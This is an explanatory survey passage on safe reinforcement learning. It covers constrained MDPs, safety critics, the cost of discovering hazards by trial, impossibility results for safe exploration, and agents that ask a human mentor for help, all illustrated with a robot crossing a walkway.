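# Risk and Data in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Exploring Hazardous Environments and Collecting Useful Samples

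## How a safe reinforcement learning agent gets its training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error rather than from worked examples with the right answers. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward scores the result. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that the total reward increases over time. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also limit harm during training, after it, or both. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising fields for it. In all three, an error can break something or hurt somebody.

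An agent's errors also provide training data, because it learns from the situations it gets into. If it never comes near a hazard, it collects no data on what that hazard looks like.

### States, actions and episodes

A legged robot might have to learn to cross a raised walkway. Its state at each time step consists of its position on the walkway, its tilt, and the angles and speeds of its joints. It takes an action, such as a set of motor commands, and the environment then produces the next state and a reward, perhaps the distance gained towards the far end. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and the purpose of training is to improve it.

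Delay makes this harder than scoring one action at a time, because an action affects later states as well as the immediate reward. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) count this as a defining feature of the field in *CAPSULE*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot and note that a slight scuff of the foot may do no harm at the time but still leave the robot beyond recovery several steps later. An *unsafe state* is one that counts as harm in itself, such as when the robot has fallen or hit something. A *danger state* is one from which the robot can reach an unsafe state within a few steps, such as when it leans out over the edge with one foot in the air. A *violation* is an entry into an unsafe state or a breach of a stated limit on cost, a number like the reward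 except that it measures harm.

Training proceeds in episodes. An episode runs from a start state until a person or the simulator resets the environment and the robot. It can end by *termination*, because of an event such as the robot falling, or by *truncation*, because time ran out. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs policy πₙ in episode n, records each transition from state to action to next state, and starts again from a new initial state after a set number of steps. The policy can change between episodes, so each episode's data depend on the policy that was running at the time.

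The data a reinforcement learning agent collects depend on its policy, whereas an image classifier trains on the same photographs however badly it performs. A robot whose policy keeps to the middle of a walkway will produce thousands of records of the middle and none of the edge. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant set of states and actions the collected data contain.

To widen its coverage, an agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action other than the one it currently estimates to be best. Taking the action with the best estimate is called exploitation. A crude but common scheme picks a random action with a small probability ε and exploits otherwise. Exploring in a video game may lose a few points, but on the walkway it can lead to a fall.

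### Writing the safety limit down

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process. A plain Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward, a distribution of start states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state affects that probability.) The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a threshold d. In the form that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, with episodes of T steps, the problem is to find the policy π that does the following:

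maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Both sums run from t = 0 to T − 1, and E is the average over randomness in the start state, the environment and the policy. The goal is to maximize average total reward while keeping average total cost at or below d. Many papers also multiply later terms by powers of a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that the near future counts more.

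Suppose the cost is 1 on the step where the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and a fall ends the episode. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, its average is the probability of falling, and d = 0.05 allows an average of one fall in twenty episodes. If a violation does not end the episode, one episode may contain several, and the average is the expected number of violations per episode. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps in such states. A cap on the expected number therefore also caps the probability, though sometimes more tightly than necessary.

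*CAPSULE* points out that an agent can satisfy a limit that applies on average and still take unsafe actions, as long as they are rare enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left as often as it likes, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, and then go right to finish. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy always goes left exactly five times. If only *expected* damage must not exceed 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step is just as good, because its average reward and average damage are both 5. But about one run in six has no damage, and about one in six has ten units or more.

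Rules of the "never" kind require the limit to hold with probability 1, or "almost surely". Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven common types of constraint, from the expected total above to a cap that must hold almost surely at every time step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires its constraints to hold almost surely even while the agent is learning. This guarantee would be desirable for a robot above a concrete floor with no net, but it can be impossible to meet. Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both assume that Gaussian noise disturbs the robot's motion. Because Gaussian noise has no maximum value, every policy has some tiny chance of taking the robot off the walkway, so a rule that it must never fall would exclude every policy. Both groups instead use a limit on expected cost that holds with high probability in every episode.

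The requirement to respect the limit "in every episode" is separate from the choice of limit. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained problems are safe only once they have converged, and may break the limit before then. This is fine for a robot that learns in a simulator, where falls do no harm and only the finished policy matters. A robot that learns on the real walkway needs each of its policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on to respect the limit, including the early ones that it runs when it has hardly any data. Wendl and colleagues note that poor reward is tolerable during learning but poor safety is not. The amount of harm that the planner accepts in training, measured as a number of violations or as an expected cost, is the *risk budget*.

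To be safe from the first episode, an agent needs information from outside its own experience. Wendl and colleagues start from a *safe baseline policy*, which respects the limit before training begins. An engineer might obtain one from a simulator or old data. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough model of the robot's dynamics, with a known bound on its error, that is accurate enough to certify at least one policy as safe. They write that nobody can certify any policy without assumptions of this sort.

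### From stored transitions to estimates of danger

Most methods in this field rely on a value network, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to come if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. Because the network is a *learned approximator*, it returns an estimate for every state and action, including those the agent has never encountered. A common training procedure goes as follows.

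1. The agent acts, and the algorithm saves each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer*, the store of past transitions. As *MAD-TD* (2024) describes, it is common to keep everything, whichever past policy collected it.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. For each one it computes a target: the reward received plus γ times the network's own estimate for the next state and the action that the current policy would take there. This estimate usually comes from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. If the episode terminated on that step, nothing follows and the target is the reward alone.
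4. It adjusts the network so that its output for the stored state and action moves towards the target, then goes back to step 2, while the agent keeps adding new transitions.

The same procedure estimates harm when cost replaces reward. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) used it to train a *safety critic*, a network that scores a state and an action by the chance of a later failure under a given policy. (*Hazard predictor* is the wider term for any learned approximator that estimates the chance of a coming violation.) The critic's training target is 1 for an unsafe state. For any other state, the target is γ times the critic's estimate for the next step. If γ = 0.9 and a fall is certain to follow, the step before the fall gets a score of 0.9 and the step before that gets 0.81. Information about the fall spreads backwards through the stored transitions, which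 is how the critic learns to recognise danger states. The buffer must contain a fall for this to work, because otherwise a critic that outputs zero everywhere fits the data perfectly.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses a problem with two actions and a permitted cost of zero to show what can happen when the training data happen to contain no unsafe events. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. Without unsafe events to learn from, the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, so the agent takes the unsafe one for its higher reward. The algorithm responds to the real violations in the usual way, by raising the weight on predicted cost. The weight grows without limit, but the agent's choice doesn't change because the predicted cost of both actions is still 0.

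Estimates are also bad where data are thin rather than completely missing, because of step 3. The next state is in the buffer, but the action that the current policy would take there may not be, because an older policy collected the transition. The target then depends on a guess about that action's value. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) defines the resulting *extrapolation error* as the gap between values computed from the buffer and values in the real environment. It also points out that giving some stored samples more weight cannot correct the error, because reweighting cannot add a state and action that were never recorded.

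In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much an agent's learning suffers when another agent collects its data. They trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. One agent played, while the other, with the same architecture but a different random initialisation, never played during training and learned from exactly the same batches in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that were sufficient for its partner. Across 57 games, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. Giving the passive agent its partner's targets (the value estimates a network is trained to match) barely helped, so errors in its own targets seemed to worsen the problem without being its root cause. It did help to make the active agent behave more randomly, which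 put more of the second-best actions into the data. In a harsher variant, they copied a trained network, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original generated. The copy started out nearly as good as it could be, but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

An agent that acts in its environment can correct its errors in a way that a passive agent cannot. If its network overrates an action, the agent tries the action, gets less reward than predicted, and lowers the estimate by training on the result. If the network underrates a danger, however, the agent corrects the error this way only by experiencing the harm, such as a fall.

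More recent work finds that agents usually err by underestimating danger. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared two established algorithms' cost estimates with true costs, which they measured by averaging over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training in several environments. This happens because the algorithms look for the lowest cost. If two actions each have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is randomly 0.1 too high or too low, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.45. Selecting the lowest estimate therefore turns random noise into a bias, and high-cost states with high rewards start to look worth visiting. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the rule-breaking during training to this bias. Their argument would apply even with a well-filled buffer,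 but scarce data make the estimates noisier.

### Too few falls, or too many

Keeping a robot away from hazards prevents harm, but it also removes examples of hazards from the training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot arm near a bag, with a buffer filled only by a cautious safety policy that may never grasp the bag. The critic learns accurately how far this policy stays from failure, but it has almost no data on actions like dragging the bag along the table, which it must score once the robot has a task to do. The shortage can also develop during a run that began with plenty of failures. Ju and colleagues warn that unsafe events become rare as the policy improves, so the training data drift towards safe samples and the predictor forgets failures it used to recognise.

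Letting the robot fail frequently fixes the shortage of failures but creates a shortage of data from later in the task. A fall usually ends the episode, so a robot that keeps falling in the first metre of the walkway will supply hundreds of examples of falling there and none from further along. Srinivasan and colleagues saw large drops in performance when they trained agents without a safety critic. They attributed the drops mainly to exploration of new policies, some of them unsafe, which led to early terminations and low reward.

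In one test environment, a narrow bridge runs straight to the goal between two pits of lava, and a longer path goes around them. With the critic in place, the agent fell in only 1% of cases while learning the task. On a simulated four-legged robot, the rate was around 5%, compared with roughly three times that without the critic. These rates are good, but the critic had already learned from failures in an earlier phase of training, where failures were tolerable. The critic's strictness also affected the agent's route. With a maximum failure probability of 0.2, the agent crossed the bridge, but with 0.05 it took the longer path, where it would collect no data about the bridge.

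### The walkway in numbers

A single example makes these trade-offs easier to calculate. The robot starts at the near end of the raised walkway, and falling off is the unsafe state. A fall terminates the episode. If the robot has not fallen after 200 steps, truncation ends the episode and the robot returns to the start. Training lasts 100,000 steps, which would make 500 episodes if the robot never fell.

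In an invented example, a robot that explores freely has a 2% chance of falling at each step, and a filter that blocks risky actions lowers this to 0.2%. The filter might be a safety critic with a cut-off, or a *shield*, which is a rule computed from a model of the environment that blocks actions that could lead to a safety violation.

The constant 2% chance is a simplification. On a real walkway, the risk is higher near the edge and just after a stumble, and it changes as the policy improves. If the risk really were constant, every state would be equally dangerous, and a hazard predictor would have no differences between states to learn.

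## Why unknown hazards cannot be learned without risk or outside help

Suppose the robot has ten ways of stepping over a gap in the walkway. Three of them sometimes make it slip, and nobody knows which three. The robot has no model of the gap, so it can find out only by trying them.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and no choice affects the later ones. Each try returns a damage signal, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. In the strictest version, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage. The agent starts with all ten actions on its list and drops an action the first time it causes damage. It never drops a safe action, because a safe action never produces a 1.

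### What it costs to find a hazard by trying

Let μ be the chance of damage each time the agent tries a particular unsafe action. For the first damage to come on try n, the n − 1 tries before it must all do no harm, which has probability (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹μ in total. The average number of tries up to and including the first damage is

Σ n(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹μ = 1/μ

where n runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. After that the agent never tries the action again. Adding up over all the unsafe actions gives the bound that Castellano and colleagues prove:

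expected tries of unsafe actions ≤ Σ 1/μₐ

Here *a* runs over the unsafe actions. The left-hand side, called the *exposure*, includes the tries that happened to do no harm. The sign is ≤ rather than = because training may stop before the agent has found every hazard. The bound holds whatever order the agent tries actions in, and it does not grow with longer training.

Suppose the three unsafe steps have a 50%, 10% and 1% chance of causing damage on each try, and the agent drops each step the first time it causes damage. On average, the agent tries them 2, 10 and 100 times, or 112 times in total. Only three of those tries cause damage, so the other 109 records in the buffer show a dangerous action causing no damage.

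This also means that a clean record is weak evidence that an action is safe. The agent has a 37% chance of trying the action with a 1% chance of damage 100 times without any damage (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it needs about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing damage. An action still on the list has not caused damage so far, but the rule never certifies that it is safe.

The search takes longer than 112 steps because the agent spends most of its time on the seven harmless actions. If it picks evenly from its list, it tries the action with a 1% chance of causing damage once every eight to ten steps, so that action takes an average of 800 to 1,000 steps to first cause damage. More generally, Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected time to find every unsafe action is finite if the agent keeps giving each remaining action some minimum share of tries and every unsafe action has at least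 a fixed minimum chance of causing damage. Their bound on this time is inversely proportional to that minimum chance, so making the rarest hazard ten times rarer makes the bound ten times longer.

Unsafe actions are harder to identify when a small chance of damage is allowed. If the limit is 1%, one instance of damage no longer shows that an action exceeds it, and the agent has to see several before it can be confident. The agent can use a sequential test, which after each try compares how likely the results so far would be if the action's risk were just over the limit with how likely they would be if it were safely below. The test can reject a safe action by chance, and making this error rarer requires more tries of the unsafe actions.

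On a walkway, the harm often comes some steps after the action that caused it. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) extends the damage signal to this case with a table B(s, a) that starts at 0 for every state and action. After a transition to state s′, the algorithm sets B(s, a) to −∞ if there was damage, or if every action available in s′ is already at −∞. The −∞ values therefore spread backwards from the fall, as a safety critic's scores do. The table is as strict as the bandit rule, since any nonzero chance of unavoidable damage rules out an action. With the Gaussian noise that many robot models assume, enough training would rule out every action.

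In both versions, the agent learns about hazards from the damage they cause. Castellano and colleagues state explicitly that a model-free method cannot avoid unsafe events during training, and their result bounds the number of these events.

### When the first accident is the last

Finding three hazards this way takes three accidents, so the robot has to survive the first two. If one slip destroys the robot and it picks at random among the ten steps, it has a (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01)/10 = 6.1% chance of slipping each time. It lasts about 16 steps on average and identifies only one hazard, usually the step with a 50% chance of causing a slip.

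In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that no way of exploring, however careful, solves this problem for an asymptotically optimal agent. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1. Value here means discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

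This demand is weak in one respect, because it measures the gap from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a pit with no exit counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. The demand is also very strong, because it covers every computable environment, including ones where the rules change on a certain date, or where an action does nothing a thousand times and then gives a reward.

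The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. It says that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, carried out for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. It becomes inaccessible when such situations stop recurring.

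If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it ends up permanently without any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the physical world could nearly always find some way to destroy itself. For example, a robot that can walk could walk off an edge. They accept that the term does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself in the first place.

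The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything over and over. Suppose the agent stops trying some plan, such as stepping off the walkway, after a limited number of attempts, say 50.

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the plan has been carried out 51 times, and from then on gives maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate it, so the agent has to do well there too.
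2. Nothing the agent has observed distinguishes the two environments, because it never makes the 51st attempt. It therefore behaves identically in both.
3. In the second environment, the best achievable value gets up to 1 whenever the agent is one step away from completing the 51st attempt. The agent's own value stays below 1, because it never completes it and the real environment has no heaven.
4. So the gap never closes in the second environment, and the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

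The agent must therefore repeat the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is under 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of this result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

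The theorem is often less relevant to a training run than its title suggests, because it concerns a single unbroken life. If a person picks the robot up after each fall and puts it back at the start, a fall is a setback but doesn't destroy the robot, so trying everything only adds setbacks. Destruction is also certain only in the limit, so it could come after a useful working life of any length.

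The result also doesn't cover agents that aim for less than asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows its prior beliefs and simply maximises expected reward. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its belief that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring for good. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because the second action might start giving 1 at step 101 and the agent would never find out. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable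 where exploring can be fatal, which seems right.

### When a safe learner cannot leave its starting set

An agent could also take only actions it can prove are safe. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, work out when this rule prevents the agent from making progress. In each round the agent picks an action a, which is safe if f\*(a) ≤ 0. The function f\* is unknown, but the agent knows a family of functions F that contains it. After each round, the agent can get a noisy reading of f\*(a). This gives it more information than whether damage occurred, because the reading can also show how much margin a safe action had left.

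The learner starts with a set of actions it knows are safe. Sridharan and Yoo note that without such a set, learning with no violations is impossible from the first round. The learner then uses its readings to rule out functions in F and plays only actions that are safe under every remaining function. As it rules out more functions, the set of provably safe actions can grow.

Sometimes it cannot grow at all. In their simplest example, f\*(a) is an unknown vector multiplied by the action, and the only action known to be safe is zero. Zero times anything is zero, so the readings carry no information, and the learner plays zero forever. The general result covers any set of actions with these properties:

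- every action in the set is safe;
- for every action outside it, some function in F agrees with f\* everywhere inside the set and makes the outside action unsafe;
- the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by at least c.

If a learner starts with such a set and must respect the limit in every round with high probability, it loses at least c per round, or cT over T rounds. More data won't help, because the second property holds even if the learner knows everything inside the set perfectly.

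Suppose the robot on the walkway has a gauge that measures the spare strength of the planks underfoot, and it knows that the first two metres will hold. If each plank's condition is unrelated to its neighbour's, even exact readings from those two metres can't rule out that the next plank is rotten. A robot that must never fall cannot step on that plank, so it never finds out. But if an engineer can guarantee that spare strength drops by at most 10 kg per metre, and the gauge shows 20 kg at the two-metre mark, the robot can walk another two metres and take new readings on the way. The robot and gauge are the same in both cases, so the robot can go further only because of what the engineer already knew about the planks.

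Sridharan and Yoo show that most of the difficulty goes away if the strict rule is relaxed so that the learner only has to keep the running total of f\*(a) small relative to the number of rounds. It can then play actions that are safe under at least one remaining function, and correct itself when a reading turns out badly. Their setting has no states, and they leave the extension to reinforcement learning for later work. But a problem with one state is the simplest case of reinforcement learning, so no general reinforcement learning algorithm can avoid the impossibility result.

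### Being able to go back

Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so any mistake can eventually be undone. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most physical systems would break before an algorithm relying on this assumption had explored much. They instead required the agent to act in ways that preserve its ability to return to earlier states.

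The agent starts in a home state s₀ and explores with an outward policy πₒ. At a random time T somebody recalls it. The outward policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

P(the agent gets from its state at time T back to s₀ using πᵣ) ≥ δ

The probability averages over chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. With δ = 0.98, the agent may have up to a 2% chance of being stranded when it is recalled. Setting δ to 1 would usually be too strict, for the same reason that a rule that the robot must never fall would be.

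Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler definitions of safety fail. The first is a list of forbidden states, which isn't enough because the same state and action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often. The second requires only that a way back exists. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is fatal, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in is not safe. The third relies on average probabilities. Suppose a gate is either always open or permanently locked, with even odds. Averaging the two cases gives a gate that opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying would seem certain to get through, when it actually has a 50% chance of being trapped.

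Checking whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm checks a stricter condition instead. It plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of the outcome. It first computes the best policy for returning and a lower bound on that policy's chance of success from each state. It then picks the most informative outward policy that keeps this bound high enough.

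The experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, using real elevation data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. The experiment measured how much each version of the method reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps.

| Exploration method | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height map) |
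|---|---|
| No safety condition | 3,214 |
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A rover that planned with average probabilities and no penalty did as badly as the unsafe one, although its limit was nominally 0.98. These figures come from one stretch of terrain, but they show that safety and exploration don't always conflict. They did conflict among the safe versions, since the rover learned almost five times as much at δ = 0.70 as at 0.98.

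Unlike the robot at the gap, the rover started with a map from orbit and could measure the height of ground it had not yet reached. Moldovan and Abbeel call it critical for safety that an agent can learn about a state and action before visiting them. If the rover could detect a crater only by driving into it, the return condition would require it to stay where it started.

The condition also protects only against getting stranded. In an ergodic environment, every policy is δ-safe for any δ. For example, if a person carries the robot back to the start after every fall, it can get back from any state, so the condition permits any number of falls. Limiting the falls themselves requires a separate constraint.

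### Ways out, and what each one assumes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that an untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, and an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot tell which beforehand. Every solution gives the agent information or protection that it could not have obtained by itself.

*Resets* protect an agent by letting it try again after an accident that would otherwise be final, so the 1/μ calculation applies again. They assume that a person can repair whatever breaks and that the harm is acceptable. In a simulator, falls do no damage, but the robot learns the simulator's hazards. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet real-world situations that its controlled training did not include, and nobody can reset it there.

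*Smoothness* means that similar states carry similar risk, as with the planks that weaken gradually. It lets the agent estimate the risk of a state from its neighbours before going there, and the next section covers algorithms that use it. This approach assumes that somebody knows how fast the risk can change, and that the risk doesn't jump. It does jump at the edge of a walkway, where placing a foot two centimetres further out can turn a safe step into a fall. An engineer can get round this by describing the state differently, for instance by including the distance to the edge, but that requires knowing that the edge matters.

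*A safe baseline policy* lets the agent act safely in the first episodes, but doesn't by itself provide information about other actions. Plaut and colleagues cite two algorithms guaranteed to satisfy a safety constraint that isn't known in advance. Both assume that the agent knows a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin, that somebody resets the agent periodically, and that the agent can observe the safety cost. Without that margin, the agent could be in the same position as the learner whose only safe action was zero.

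*A partial model* lets the agent work out some consequences without experiencing them. It might be a rough dynamics model with bounded error, like the one Vignola and colleagues use, or the map from orbit. Shields rely on a model too. This approach assumes that the stated error bound is true. If an engineer sets the bound too small, the safety proof does not apply to the actual robot.

Several of these usually appear together. When a method is claimed to learn safely, a planner can ask which of them it relies on. If the answer seems to be none, the method probably relies on an unstated one.

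### Asking a mentor

The remaining option is to let the agent ask for help. Cohen and colleagues follow their theorem with an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. Instead, it hands control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. In the long run, it collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of handing over control goes to zero. They let the mentor choose the actions instead of just vetoing bad ones, because a person may never think of a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. Mentee is idealised, because it has to keep probabilities over all computable environments, which no real computer can do.

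Plaut and colleagues look for a guarantee without that machinery. In their model, the agent sees an input at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over T steps, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. It never observes these chances. A mentor who has to answer at every step could do the job alone, so the number of questions should be *sublinear*, meaning that the fraction of steps with a question goes to zero as T grows.

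They also assume a form of smoothness called *local generalisation*. If the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another input a distance D away, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most LD, for some constant L.

Even with local generalisation and a mentor who is never wrong, any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions has, in the worst case, a probability of catastrophe that approaches 1 as T grows. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the inputs into many small sections, where the correct action in each is unrelated to the correct action in neighbouring sections. There are far more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but the agent guesses so often that the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

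Over 10,000 steps, with 100 questions and 1,000 sections, an agent with two actions and L = 1 guesses wrong about 4,500 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.025%, so the probability of finishing safely is about a third. Over a million steps, with 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, each wrong guess carries about a thirtieth of the risk, but the agent makes over a hundred times as many, so the probability of finishing safely falls to about 2%.

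The construction works only because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. This usually means that the class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. They also require either that the inputs are not too concentrated in one place or that the class is simple by a stricter measure. Under these conditions, the fraction of steps on which their algorithm asks the mentor for help goes to zero, and so does the gap between the agent's total chance of catastrophe and the mentor's.

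The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor on randomly timed questions. At each step it draws a policy according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if it has seen the mentor take the same action for a similar input, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be. If L = 1, for example, 100 mistakes that are each within 0.001 of a suitable example add at most 0.1 to the total risk.

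In that model the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Its actions may affect later inputs, but Plaut and colleagues compare it with the mentor on the inputs the agent itself meets, so the comparison doesn't penalize it for getting into situations that are bad for both. A robot on a walkway also has to get across, and one bad step can put it somewhere the mentor would never have been. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case, with unlimited numbers of states, some irreversible mistakes, and no resets. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, which closes the loophole in asymptotic optimality. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent that takes the bad one counts as failing at every later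 step, even though it can no longer do any better.

The proof reuses the earlier kind of algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every way of scoring catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including scores for drifting into states the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues split the shortfall in reward into the part due to being in worse states and the part due to taking worse actions in them, and show that the total is at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe. That bound shrinks as T grows, so the shortfall per step goes to zero.

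If n numbers describe the state, the questions and the shortfall both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so their averages per step fall slowly. With n = 2, for example the robot's position along and across the walkway, the robot would ask about 100,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants. With n = 20, which is modest for a legged robot with its tilt and all its joints, it would ask about 720,000. These are worst-case bounds, and a real robot might need far fewer questions, but at that rate the operator could hardly ever leave it unattended.

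Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs the class of possible mentor policies, a full view of the state, and a reliable way to tell when a state is unfamiliar, which remains an open problem. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an operator who would eventually walk the robot off the edge teaches it to do the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, since the mentor would not have to cover the whole state space one question at a time.

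## Setting a risk budget and exploring within it

Even with a safe baseline policy, a rough model or somebody to reset the robot, the planner has to decide how much harm to accept while the robot explores. Researchers have proved guarantees for three kinds of risk budget: total violation may keep growing, but more slowly than training time; it must stay below a fixed ceiling, however long training lasts; or it must be zero.

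Most of these guarantees use the limit d on expected cost per episode, and measure violation as the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds it. If d = 0.05 on the walkway, a policy with a 12% chance of falling in an episode adds 0.07 to the total, and a policy with a 4% chance adds nothing. A robot that stays exactly at the limit for 500 episodes therefore has zero violation and uses none of its budget, but falls 25 times on average. If 25 falls are too many, the planner has to lower d.

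A stricter budget slows learning. This slowdown is usually measured as *regret*, the total reward lost compared with running the best safe policy from the first episode. In the bounds below, K is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps in each, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. All the bounds hold with high probability and omit constants and logarithmic factors.

### Letting violations grow slowly

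The loosest budget needs the least prior knowledge. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) assumes only that some policy respects the limit, and the agent doesn't have to know which one. In one of the paper's algorithms, the agent considers all the models that fit its data so far, picks the most favourable, and runs that model's best policy. If the model underestimates a hazard, the agent breaches the limit and the new data correct the model.

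Regret and total violation both grow at most in proportion to √K. At this rate, a total violation of 10 after 100 episodes would reach 100 after 10,000 episodes. The total keeps rising, but the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Two of the four algorithms by Efroni and colleagues have a weaker guarantee, which covers only the signed sum of deviations from the risk limit, so cautious episodes can cancel out dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of falling per episode, and the robot has a 25% chance in each of 10 episodes and then no chance in the next 40. The first 10 episodes exceed the limit by 0.2 each, and the next 40 are under it by 0.05 each, so both groups total 2. The signed sum is zero, although the robot spent 10 episodes at five times the permitted risk. These two algorithms adjust how heavily they penalize risk as they learn, and Efroni and colleagues point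 out that many practical algorithms work in the same way.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, do not let safe steps offset unsafe ones. They give every state a cost, call a state unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold, and add up the excess across all steps. The agent first treats every state as safe, and marks a state as unsafe once its measured cost, minus an error margin, exceeds the threshold. It then works backwards and marks any state where every action has led to a marked state at least once, much as the −∞ values spread in *Assured RL*.

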